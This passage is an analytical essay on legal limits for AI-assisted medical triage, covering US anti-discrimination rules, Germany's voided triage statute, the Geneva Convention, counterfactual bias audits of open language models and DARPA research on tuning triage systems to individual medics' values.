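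The duty to examine a tool applies only when the tool uses inputs that "measure" a protected trait. A postcode or an insurance policy doesn't measure race, although either can be a proxy for it. A tool that uses only such inputs seems to fall under the general ban but not the duties to identify and mitigate.

These duties fall on the hospital, but the developer knows which inputs the model uses. Once the model card duty ends, a hospital will need to ask for the list of inputs in its contract. Section 1557 probably doesn't cover a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public and takes no federal health funding.

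In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out the gender identity provisions of the 2024 regulation that contains section 92.210. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the provisions the court removed. Section 92.210 is not among them and remains in force, as does the rest of the regulation.

The second change may matter more. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change took effect immediately, without public comment. HHS will still consider statistical gaps between groups as evidence of intent to discriminate.

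Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may come to interpret the two in the same way, but it did not say so when it announced the change. If HHS does interpret them the same way, it would probably not act against a hospital whose software under-triages Black patients without evidence that the hospital intended to discriminate. The hospital would still have to look for risky inputs, because that duty applies before anyone has been harmed.

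### Disability and the pandemic rationing plans

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. It became a limit on triage in 2020, when disability groups complained to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) about state plans for rationing ventilators. Alabama's 2010 plan listed severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator in a mass emergency. HHS closed that case in April 2020 after the state confirmed that it no longer used the plan. In August 2020 Utah agreed to stop counting patients' long-term life expectancy and to adjust its scoring for people whose disability distorts the score. It also agreed that hospitals should not reallocate ventilators that disabled patients had brought from home.

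HHS turned this approach into regulation in 2024. Blumberg explains in *The 504 Regulations Now Explicitly Prohibit Healthcare Discrimination Based on Disability* that section 84.56 forbids providers to deny or limit medical treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgement that the patient will burden others, or a belief that a disabled life is worth less. Section 84.57 forbids providers to ration care with tools that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life. *Update on Texas v Kennedy* (2025), by the disability rights organisation DREDF, lists allocating ventilators in a pandemic among the decisions covered.

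A triage score may not subtract points merely because a patient has Down's syndrome. A system also may not rank patients by quality-adjusted life years if a year with a disability counts for less than a year without one. A provider may still refuse a treatment for a genuine medical reason, such as that it would not work for that patient.

Texas and other states asked a court to strike down the entire 2024 rule, then settled with HHS. The American Association of People with Disabilities (2026) reported that on 23 September 2026 the judge removed only the requirements on serving disabled people in the community instead of in institutions. The list in State of Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) does not include the provisions on medical treatment. The motion proposes that the court dismiss the states' remaining claims without prejudice, which would leave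 the states free to sue again.

The section 504 rules also still forbid criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the provider can show that the criteria are necessary. A hospital can therefore break these rules unintentionally through the effects of its software. For race discrimination, HHS now looks for intent, at least under Title VI.

### The German statute and the two decisions

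During the COVID-19 pandemic, before any German hospital had to choose between patients, people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that nothing protected them if intensive care ran short. In *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), the court held that parliament, by failing to protect them, had violated the constitutional ban on disadvantaging people because of disability.

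No binding rules existed, only recommendations from several professional bodies. An association of intensive care doctors stated in its recommendations that disability must not affect priority, but it also treated other serious illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor outlook. The Court saw a risk that doctors would confuse a disability with such an illness, or assume that a disabled patient had worse prospects. It accepted the likelihood of survival as a criterion, but only for the acute episode. If a patient will probably recover from pneumonia, doctors may not give her lower priority because she is likely to die younger than others.

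Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which covered shortages of intensive care caused at least partly by an infectious disease. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the statute allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and required them to disregard disability, age and frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' intensive care experience generally had to examine the patients independently and agree, so an autonomous triage system could not have made the decision lawfully, however accurate it was.

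Section 5c also banned what German lawyers call ex-post triage, in which doctors withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another. Suppose a man on the last ventilator has a 20% chance of surviving, and a woman arrives who would have an 80% chance on it. Either would die without it. Under the ban, he keeps the ventilator, and the expected number of survivors is 0.2. Moving it to her would raise that number to 0.8.

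According to Aussiedlerbote's *Medical association*, fourteen emergency and intensive care doctors challenged the statute with the support of the doctors' union Marburger Bund. They objected that it interfered with their professional freedom and conscience. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published the further argument that the ban on ex-post triage made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. Patients with failing lungs tend to arrive one at a time and cannot wait, so whoever comes first gets the ventilator, and doctors seldom compare two people's chances.

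This objection is strong but somewhat overstated, because doctors do have to choose when a machine becomes free and several patients are waiting. There is also a serious argument for the ban. Without it, a patient on a ventilator would have to be ranked above every new arrival to keep it, and people with lower chances of survival, including some disabled people, would lose most often. Software makes this worry more concrete, because an A4 system that re-scores everyone each hour could flag the weakest patient on the ward whenever someone new came in, which few doctors would do by hand.

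In a decision published in November 2025, the Court declared section 5c void by six votes to two. It found that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it because the subject belongs to the states. The claim based on conscience failed because the doctors had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. The Court did not rule on the substance of the ban on ex-post triage or any other part of the statute.

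The 2021 duty to protect disabled people remains, and it now falls mainly on Germany's sixteen state parliaments. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners asked the states for uniform rules. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, the German disability council, fears in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that protection will depend on where a patient lives. Many doctors want no statute. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, argues that triage can never be regulated by law because each case needs its own medical judgement.

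If that editorial is right, its argument counts against autonomous triage at least as much as against legislation, since software also applies a rule written before the patient arrived. The decision did not make ex-post triage lawful. Section 5c no longer binds doctors, but *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), by the law firm Heuking, links the ruling to their risk of criminal liability. Taking a man off a ventilator against his will could be homicide, and German lawyers disagree about whether saving someone else would justify it. A developer would be wise to let its system rank patients only for machines that are not in use.

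### Urgent medical reasons in war

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment" for wounded and sick members of armed forces. This limits the permitted reasons more strictly than any of the civilian rules above. The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. It thus made Larrey's 1790s practice of treating enemy soldiers according to medical need a legal requirement.

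Article 12 allows only medical reasons to set the order of treatment, whereas civilian discrimination law lists forbidden reasons and permits the rest. Under Article 12, a developer therefore cannot defend an input by showing that it is missing from a list of forbidden ones. Rank, unit and nationality cannot be used to set the order. Neither can a prediction of how soon a soldier can fight again, even though it comes from medical data, because an army's need for soldiers is not a medical reason. A system tuned to a particular medic's priorities would have to leave out any preference for that medic's own side.

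The wording is less clear about patients who will probably die even with treatment. NATO armies use the category "expectant" for casualties so badly injured that treating them would lead to other patients' deaths. That is a medical reason, but putting the most severely wounded last fits awkwardly with the word "urgent". Software that assigned this category would rely on a survival estimate and share its weaknesses.

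### Why deleting a trait is not enough

A model can often reconstruct a patient's race, disability or nationality even if a developer removes them from the data to comply with all these rules. Language, insurance, postcode and earlier hospital visits all correlate with race in the United States, and a drug list can reveal a disability.

The choice of what to predict can do the same damage. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores, although race was not an input. Obermeyer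 and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A triage rule that treats every reading the same can still produce unequal results by race if the measurement is less accurate for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, read too high more often in people with dark skin. Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported in 2020 that when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. Software that applied the Emergency Severity Index's 92% limit to everyone would miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in the Black patients.

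Survival estimates raise the same difficulty for disability. Suppose two 45-year-olds with pneumonia each have a 70% chance of surviving it, but one has a condition that limits life expectancy to 60 and the other can expect to reach 82. A system that predicts survival of the illness ranks them equally. One that predicts years of life gained gives the first patient 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 years and the second 0.7 × 37 = 25.9, so it always ranks the second higher. The German Court's limit to the acute episode excludes ranking by years gained, as would the terms that Utah accepted.

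Estimates of short-term survival can also be wrong. Many pandemic plans used the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs and assesses brain function by how a patient opens her eyes, speaks and moves. A woman who has never spoken because of cerebral palsy gets the lowest mark for speech, which adds two points to her score even though she is no sicker for it. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh reserved the highest priority band for scores below 6, so a rise from 5 to 7 would move her into the next band. Utah's promise to adjust its scoring was meant to address this problem.

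A model trained on past outcomes can also reproduce earlier doctors' pessimism. If full treatment would save 70 of 100 disabled patients, but doctors gave up early on 20, who died, the records would show 56 survivors, 70% of the remaining 80. The model then learns a survival rate of 56%, compared with 70% for other patients, and the system ranks the next disabled patient lower for a ventilator. The estimate matches the records, so a calibration test would not reveal the error.

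If a disability reduces a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness, the German Court's criterion allows doctors to count that, so a disabled patient can lawfully be ranked below another. The law forbids basing the estimate on a stereotype, but an outsider can hardly check for this if the model does not show how much the diagnosis contributed.

### Changing only the patient's stated identity

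A counterfactual audit tests whether a system reacts to a trait directly. The auditor gives it the same case twice, changing only that trait, and compares the answers. Differences in how sick different groups of patients are therefore cannot explain the result.

In October 2026 Aljohani and colleagues published such an audit of open language models, which hospitals can run on their own computers. They gave each model 352 records from a children's emergency department and asked it to assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index. They then added one line to the record, such as the patient's race, need for an interpreter, insurance or housing, and asked again. They instructed the models to ignore such information. They excluded one of the ten models from the comparison because it answered consistently in only 3.7% of cases when asked the same question repeatedly.

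The table gives the results for lines about race or language.

| Model | Level unchanged | Less urgent | More urgent | Changed by more than one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 87.4% | 7.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 77.2% | 6.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
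| MedGemma-27B-IT | 59.5% | 31.3% | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 20.9% | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 28.3% | 27.4% | 44.3% | 54.9% |

Neither size nor medical training kept a model's answers stable. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, changed its answer in more than half the cases, and two medical models were among the four least stable. Across all kinds of added line, the fine-tuned Qwen model changed its answer 5.3% of the time, compared with 16.0% before fine-tuning.

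A model can also pass the test by ignoring everything added to the record, so the researchers ran a control with lines that should affect urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, compared with 85.8% of cases for the original version. The fine-tuned model had become better at distinguishing relevant lines from irrelevant ones.

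The percentages in the table show how often adding a line to a patient's record changed the model's answer. They include the effect of adding any line at all, so they are not rates of discrimination. Adding that the patient was White changed the original Qwen model's answer in 15.9% of cases, and adding that the patient was Black changed it in 19.0%. Most of this is instability that affects everyone. The difference is smaller in the fine-tuned model, which changed its answer in 17 of 352 cases for White patients and 15 for Black patients. A model that changes its answer in 72% of cases because of one irrelevant line is unfit for triage even if it treats no group worse.

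Comparing the lines with each other is more informative about bias, which does not always run in the expected direction. The original Qwen model raised the urgency of 17.1% of children who needed an interpreter and 4.8% of those who spoke English. It lowered the urgency of 18.2% of children in stable housing but only about 2.6% of homeless children. These shifts mostly favour disadvantaged patients, perhaps because the model treats hardship as a warning sign. Such caution can be sensible, but under a rule that bans national origin as a reason, a child's family could still object that the need for an interpreter should have made no difference.

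Under the nurses' rule, crowding must not affect a patient's level. The fine-tuned model lowered urgency in 10.5% of cases when the line mentioned a busy night or weekend, and in 6.5% when it mentioned a weekday. But the model lowered urgency less often for a crowded department than for a quiet one (6.0% against 9.9%), so it had not learned to consistently downgrade patients when the department was busy.

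In a repeat of the audit on 245 textbook-style cases, most models kept their answers more often. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 73.7% of cases, compared with 47.2% in the first audit, which suggests that tidy cases understate how often a model will change its answer on real records. The fine-tuned model was again among the most consistent, but its training data also included 245 textbook-style cases, so it may have already seen some or all of the test cases.

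Some shifts in triage level are medically justified. Changing the woman with nausea into a man could reasonably alter her level, because women more often have atypical heart attack symptoms, and an ambulance crew's advance warning is evidence of how ill a patient is. Aljohani and colleagues therefore call every change "sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes without clinical justification. A clinician has to judge which changes are justified. Testing one trait at a time also misses the effects of combinations. An earlier audit that Aljohani and colleagues describe found preferences that depended on sex and race together.

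### What a null result can show

The test of ChatGPT Health included a counterfactual audit in which researchers varied each patient's stated race and gender. They found no significant effect of either. This is mildly reassuring about large and direct effects, but the researchers cautioned that their results did not rule out clinically important differences.

The comparison of missed emergencies was very small, with 64 responses about clear emergencies, 32 for each race. If the responses were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 24 percentage points either way. Both groups used the same four vignettes, which probably narrows the margin, but the comparison could easily have missed a real gap of ten points.

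A larger test with the same design would still show only whether the model reacts to a stated label. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain seldom state their race. If they reveal it at all, they do so through their wording, neighbourhood or insurance, which such a test holds constant. A model could give identical answers within every pair and still miss more emergencies in Black patients because of errors in oximeter readings.

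Finding that kind of harm requires comparing how often the system under-triages real emergencies in each group. The Kaiser Permanente study did this for nurses and found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage. If software missed 5% of emergencies in one group and 5.9% in the other, a gap of about that size, a test would need about 9,500 emergencies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If one visit in twenty is an emergency, that means about 190,000 visits per group. Few hospitals could run this test alone, so developers or large health systems would have to pool their records. They would also have to keep recording race for the test, even if the model never uses it.

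## Matching the system to the clinician who delegates

Testing a system for missed emergencies or for bias requires some agreement on the right decision. Experienced clinicians sometimes disagree even when they know the same facts. An army medic who can treat only one of two wounded people might choose the one with the worse wound, the one from her own unit or the one who did not start the fight, and no measure of accuracy can settle which choice is right.

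The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up a programme called In the Moment to study such decisions. Its announcement (DARPA, 2022) gave the example of two experienced leaders who choose differently in the same battlefield scenario. The programme tries to copy a particular person's decisions rather than find one correct decision. Researchers measure a few attributes of how a trusted expert makes decisions, set the software to the same values and score how closely the software matches the expert.

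DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines an attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. The hypothesis is that people will be more willing to delegate to a system that shares their attributes. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as this willingness to delegate and contrasts it with the usual focus on error rates. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, quote the programme's aim of systems that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", which means A3 or A4 on Liu and Liu's scale.

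### One explosion and four attributes

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with one army medic and two casualties. Patient A set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from the abdomen. Patient B, one of the victims, is bleeding moderately from the upper arm. With a few added details, the scenario illustrates the four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues), which reports the programme's main results.

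- Merit focus is how much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation affects their priority. A medic with a high merit focus treats the victim first, although the bomber's wound is worse.
- Affiliation focus is how much priority depends on ties to the medic's own unit. If Patient B belongs to that unit and a stranger has the same arm wound, a medic with a high affiliation focus goes to Patient B.
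- Personal safety is how much the medic puts their own safety first. If there could be a second bomb, a medic with a high value waits until someone has cleared the area.
- Search or stay is how much the medic favours looking for more casualties over treating those already found. If someone is shouting behind a wall, a medic with a high value goes to look.

Merit and affiliation concern who the patients are, while personal safety and search or stay concern what the medic does. A personal safety setting makes sense only if the system directs a person, because software has no body to protect. Search or stay is partly a medical question, since the right answer depends on how many people may be behind the wall and how long Patient B can wait.

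DARPA acknowledges that no standard set of attributes exists, and the programme's lists have changed. Adams and colleagues used quality of life after treatment and the number of lives saved instead of "personal safety" and "search or stay". They also defined "ingroup bias" in almost the same way that McVay and colleagues define "affiliation focus", which is a newer, more neutral-sounding name for the same tendency.

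### The 2024 dataset

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's early work on language models. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Each scenario's writer labelled the possible answers as showing a high or low level of an attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels.

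In one scenario, an ambulance technician has loaded a wounded man when her partner reports an equally serious casualty inside a shop. The man in the ambulance is an armed robber, the other casualty is the clerk he shot, and the ambulance has room for only one of them. Continuing care is the tendency to stay with a patient whose treatment has begun, so taking the robber shows high continuing care and swapping him for the clerk shows low continuing care.

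The researchers set a model's level of an attribute by prompting, without retraining. The prompt defined the attribute, described how a person with a high or low level behaves, and told the model to decide that way. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they added a weighted vote. They ran the model five times with the prompt for the desired level and five times with the opposite prompt, then subtracted each option's opposite-prompt votes from its desired-prompt votes. Suppose the desired level is high care. If the high-care prompt produces four votes for the robber and one for the clerk, and the low-care prompt produces two for the robber and three for the clerk, the robber scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the clerk 1 − 3 = −2, so the system chooses the robber.

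The table shows how often each model chose the answer labelled with the requested level, averaged over the six attributes. The first figure in each pair is for high levels and the second for low levels.

| Model | No setting | Prompt alone | Prompt and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% / 50.6% | 79.6% / 76.1% | 83.0% / 86.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5% / 45.5% | 73.0% / 64.2% | 80.5% / 84.9% |
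| Llama 2 7B | 54.9% / 45.1% | 68.9% / 54.8% | 75.0% / 75.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 60.6% / 39.4% | 58.3% / 38.6% | 46.5% / 48.9% |

Three of the four models followed the settings fairly well, but Falcon hardly followed them at all. For Llama 2 13B, adding votes from the desired prompt alone brought no improvement, so the gain came from subtracting votes from the opposite prompt. These models are now old, and some of the averages come from very few scenarios, with only three for protocol focus. The percentages also measure only how well a model follows a setting, so a model that scores 100% could still make poor medical decisions.

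*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tested newer models on the same dataset using only prompts. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 74.1% and a version of Mistral with a tenth as many parameters averaged 75.0%, so the larger model did no better there. The paper also shows how a setting can reverse a medical judgement. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a setting, the model treated the thief first. When set to high moral desert, it chose the other person, citing their greater "moral merit".

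### Turning a preference into a number

Adams and colleagues replaced the high and low prompts with a scale from 0 to 100. Their language model rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, guided by some worked examples, instead of choosing an option itself. The system then calculates which rating is closest to the target and selects that option. If the target for ingroup bias is 90 and the model rates treating a comrade at 100 and treating an enemy at 0, the distances are 10 and 90, so the system chooses to treat the comrade. The method raised the alignment score by an average of 31% over a baseline model with no target.

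Choosing the option nearest to a clinician's own value can exaggerate a mild preference. In a scenario from Adams and colleagues, treating the comrade has an ingroup bias value of 100 and treating the enemy a value of 10. A medic whose own value is 60 favours her unit only somewhat, but a system set to 60 would treat the comrade every time it faced this choice, because 60 is closer to 100 than to 10.

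The alignment score can miss such differences because it compares averages. It equals 1 minus the gap between the target and the average value of the system's choices, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a medic favours her unit in five of ten scenarios, which gives a target of 0.5. A system that favours it only in the other five also averages 0.5 and scores a perfect 1, although it disagrees with her in all ten.

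### What the military medical staff chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and analysed the results of 64. Each participant first responded to scenarios that measured their attributes. The researchers then showed them decisions by a system set close to their values, one set far from those values and a baseline with no setting, and asked how much they trusted each.

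Trust tended to be higher when the match was closer, with a correlation of 0.22 for systems matched on one attribute and 0.23 for systems matched on several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust in each case.

When participants had to delegate to either the matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Each one-unit rise in the match multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. An 85% preference is compatible with a weak correlation, because a forced choice shows which system someone prefers but not how strongly. If every medic trusted the matched system only slightly more than the baseline, they would still choose it every time.

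The forced choice also did not allow participants to delegate to neither system. Kitware developed the system that Adams and colleagues describe, and its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the programme's goal as raising the preference for matched systems over baselines from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents the same figures as the share of human decisions delegated to AI. The experiment did not test that much bigger claim, since a medic who prefers one of two systems may still want to decide for herself.

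In the study, participants' answers to the written scenarios predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and how they reacted to a threat. The attributes therefore seem to describe real habits, at least in simulation.

But the experiment had no patients, so it cannot show that matched systems save more lives. A system matched to a medic who searches for too long would copy that habit, and she might trust it more as a result. Smith and colleagues found a similar effect in 263 civilians with no medical training. When a decision-maker made the same choice as they had, their odds of giving it a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The correlations, 0.15 and 0.22 in two samples, were close to those for the military staff, even though the civilians could not judge the medicine. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust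 in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians relied most on an AI system in 49 cases where its answer was wrong.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether explanations increase trust. They conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the decision, but the differences behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

British researchers ran trials with the programme's tools at two military sites in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's laboratory, medics reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and judged whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This design cleanly tests whether people trust a decision-maker who resembles them, but it doesn't measure any reluctance to hand a life-or-death decision to software. Dstl had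 not yet published its analysis.

### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

Two people can make the same decision for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the decision from the reasons in an online experiment with 121 members of the public in the United States and Britain. The researchers measured each person's values with a questionnaire and built three AI advisors based on the answers.

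One of the eight dilemmas was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who values friendship above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because being there shows care. A second recommended it because it would strengthen the person's reputation. A third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

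People choosing among three advisors most often picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40%). The advisor that matched both their reasons and their decision got 31%, and the one that matched only their decision got 29%. People may value advice that challenges their decision but starts from what they care about.

The preference faded when participants considered the same advisors for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or apologising to someone. Participants could also refuse all three advisors. They did so in 12% of choices when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for review and 38% when it would act. The comparison between consulting and acting is more reliable because both used the same six tasks. Among people willing to let an advisor act, each advisor got about a third of the choices, so a full match gave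 no detectable advantage.

Differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with the 85% result. The military staff had to delegate to one of two systems and had seen decisions on triage like their own, whereas Park and colleagues' participants chose advisors for unfamiliar tasks based on an earlier impression. Their "matching" decision was also inferred from their questionnaire answers and may not be what they would have done. All the tasks were hypothetical, and none was clinical. The refusals are still a useful warning about triage. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) similarly found that even when people rated their trust as high, they kept control in 79.3% of trials by checking the AI's work or rejecting its help.

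A triage system's reasons matter because they determine what it does with the next patient. Suppose a comrade has internal bleeding and an enemy soldier has a leg wound. One system treats the comrade first for the medical reason that internal bleeding is more dangerous, and another does so because he is a comrade. A medic who would also treat him first agrees with both. But if the next enemy soldier has internal bleeding and the next comrade has a leg wound, the first system treats the enemy soldier first, while the second still starts with the comrade.

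### A faithful copy of an unlawful preference

Adams and colleagues present almost exactly this case. A medic must choose between a soldier from her own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. Under the scenario's rules of engagement, she is to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. The baseline model's output cited those rules and selected the enemy for treatment. The system set to an ingroup bias of 90 selected the comrade because of his closer group affiliation.

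The First Geneva Convention lets only urgent medical reasons set the order of treatment among wounded soldiers. Treating the comrade first could therefore be lawful if his injuries were more urgent, but not because he is a comrade. The baseline model had followed this rule, and matching it to a medic's preference made it break the rule. A high merit focus would cause the same problem if the bomber were an enemy soldier, because guilt is not a medical reason. In an American civilian hospital, the older quality-of-life attribute could violate the ban on discounting the value of a disabled person's life.

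The way researchers measure success makes this conflict hard to notice. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which Kitware cites as the published version of its method, defines a steerable benchmark as one that tests whether a model can follow any trade-off between values. A system that refused to favour its own unit would lose points for missing the target. In the 2024 dataset, the prompt for low fairness instructed the model to favour members of its own group and said that "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) notes that the programme has advisers on ethical and legal questions. Such a prompt is reasonable in an experiment, where researchers need to know whether a setting works in both directions, but not in a product, where someone could leave the setting on.

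### Whether the legal limits should come first

One solution is to fix the legal limits before matching the system to a clinician, so that personal settings can only choose among lawful options. The simplest argument for this is that a medic cannot delegate a permission she does not have. If she may not treat a comrade before an enemy who needs care more urgently, software acting for her may not do so either, however well it copies her.

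Software also makes the preference more consistent. A medic who leans towards her own unit may still treat an enemy first when she sees how badly he is hurt, but a system that picks the option nearest its target will apply the same setting every time. If an army copied that setting to fifty aid posts, the same bias would affect every similar choice at all of them. The benefit is a modest rise in trust, with no evidence yet of better care.

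The case against limits is that if experts disagree and no answer is right, as the programme assumes, whoever sets the limits imposes one set of values on everyone else. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a simulated pandemic in which experts weighed official guidelines, available resources and their own moral values when deciding whether to send patients home, to a ward or to intensive care. A limit that overrides those values might make clinicians trust the system less, and any who switch it off lose whatever speed it offered. Merit and affiliation could be the attributes that matter most for trust.

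Fixed limits can also hide a preference without removing it. Human medics already favour some patients, mostly without a record, and an untuned model has preferences that nobody chose. Measuring an affiliation focus of 80 at least makes the preference visible. If a rule against acting on affiliation also discouraged people from measuring its influence, an army would learn less about how its medics treat enemy wounded.

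The argument about disagreement is the weakest of these, because experts can disagree about a question that the law has already settled. Some medics would treat the victim before the bomber and others would not, but their disagreement does not permit an army to let each medic's software decide. The concern about trust is more serious, and it is testable. McVay and colleagues compared matched systems with unmatched ones. A further experiment could add a system that is matched on personal safety and search or stay but barred from using merit or affiliation, and measure how much trust remains. The worry about hidden preferences is a reason to keep measuring all the attributes, including those the system may not act on.

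Fixing the limits first therefore seems right, and it leaves more room for matching than its critics fear. One of Hu and colleagues' scenarios has six casualties, a medic and an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three patients herself and leave three to the assistant, or the two can treat all six together. Suppose each of the medic's own patients would have a 90% chance of survival and each of the assistant's 30%, while working together would give every patient a 60% chance. Either way, the expected number of survivors is 3.6. A system could reasonably follow the medic's attitude to risk in this choice, provided she does not divide the patients by uniform or blame.

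*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether it is sensible to delegate to a system depends on how well its values match the delegator's, how accurate it is and which actions are open to it. Trusting a system with any problem that might arise would require a near-perfect match and complete confidence in its judgement. The argument suggests that an imperfect match could be acceptable if the system had fewer actions open to it, which supports limiting what a delegated system may do.

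Developers could also limit what the system knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a designer who must decide which facts about patients to reveal to an AI that may not share the designer's aims. More information makes a well-aligned system more useful but a misaligned one more harmful. The best policy in the model is to reveal the facts that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and to leave the remaining patients undistinguished. A triage system might then receive the signs of internal bleeding but not the patient's unit or role in the attack. Hiding the unit and role would block the most direct route to favouritism, though the system could infer them from a photograph of a uniform or the language a patient speaks.

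In the scenario with the comrade and the enemy, a developer can check whether the limits hold by switching the two soldiers' sides and keeping their wounds the same. The soldier with the internal injuries is then the enemy. A system that ranks patients by urgency should still put the same wound first, but one that follows an ingroup bias of 90 will change its answer, even if its answer before the switch was lawful. The developer should repeat the test at every personal setting a medic can choose, because a system that passes at an affiliation focus of 10 may fail at 90.

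## Handing triage to a system under written conditions

Clinicians delegated medical decisions in writing long before anyone proposed delegating them to software. A standing order authorises nurses to begin specified tests or treatments for anyone who meets written criteria. When a man with chest pain reaches an emergency department, for example, the triage nurse can usually start an electrocardiogram without asking a doctor, because the hospital has a standing order for that complaint. A doctor has approved the rule but not its use on this man, and an A3 system works in the same way.

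### What a standing order has to specify

Hospitals that take part in Medicare may use standing orders only if the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy approve each order and review it regularly, the order follows recognised guidelines, and a responsible practitioner signs for its use in the patient's record. California's more detailed nursing regulations require a written procedure when nurses take on functions that would otherwise count as practising medicine. The procedure must state what the nurses may do and in which circumstances, what training they need, how the employer will check their competence, how closely a doctor supervises them and when they must contact a doctor immediately. The employer also keeps a list of the nurses it has authorised.

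The doctors who approved a standing order can withdraw it, the doctor treating a patient can override it, and the nurse can decline to apply it if it looks wrong for that patient. Software can meet some of these conditions better than a nurse can, but it can hardly meet others.

| Condition | Can software meet it? |
|---|---|
| Keep to the listed patients and actions | Yes; code can block everything else |
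| Record each use | Yes, and more completely than a busy nurse |
| Call a clinician in listed circumstances | Yes, if the circumstance appears in its data |
| Show competence | Partly; a test covers one version, and the next may behave differently |
| Decline when the order does not suit the patient | Only for reasons that somebody anticipated |
| Answer to a licensing board | No; a person or company has to do so |

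The ability to decline matters most at the triage desk. A patient may insist that she only has a stomach bug while sweating and holding on to the counter. A nurse will notice this without a protocol that mentions it, but software that receives only a complaint and vital signs will not, so its written conditions have to be much tighter than a nurse's.

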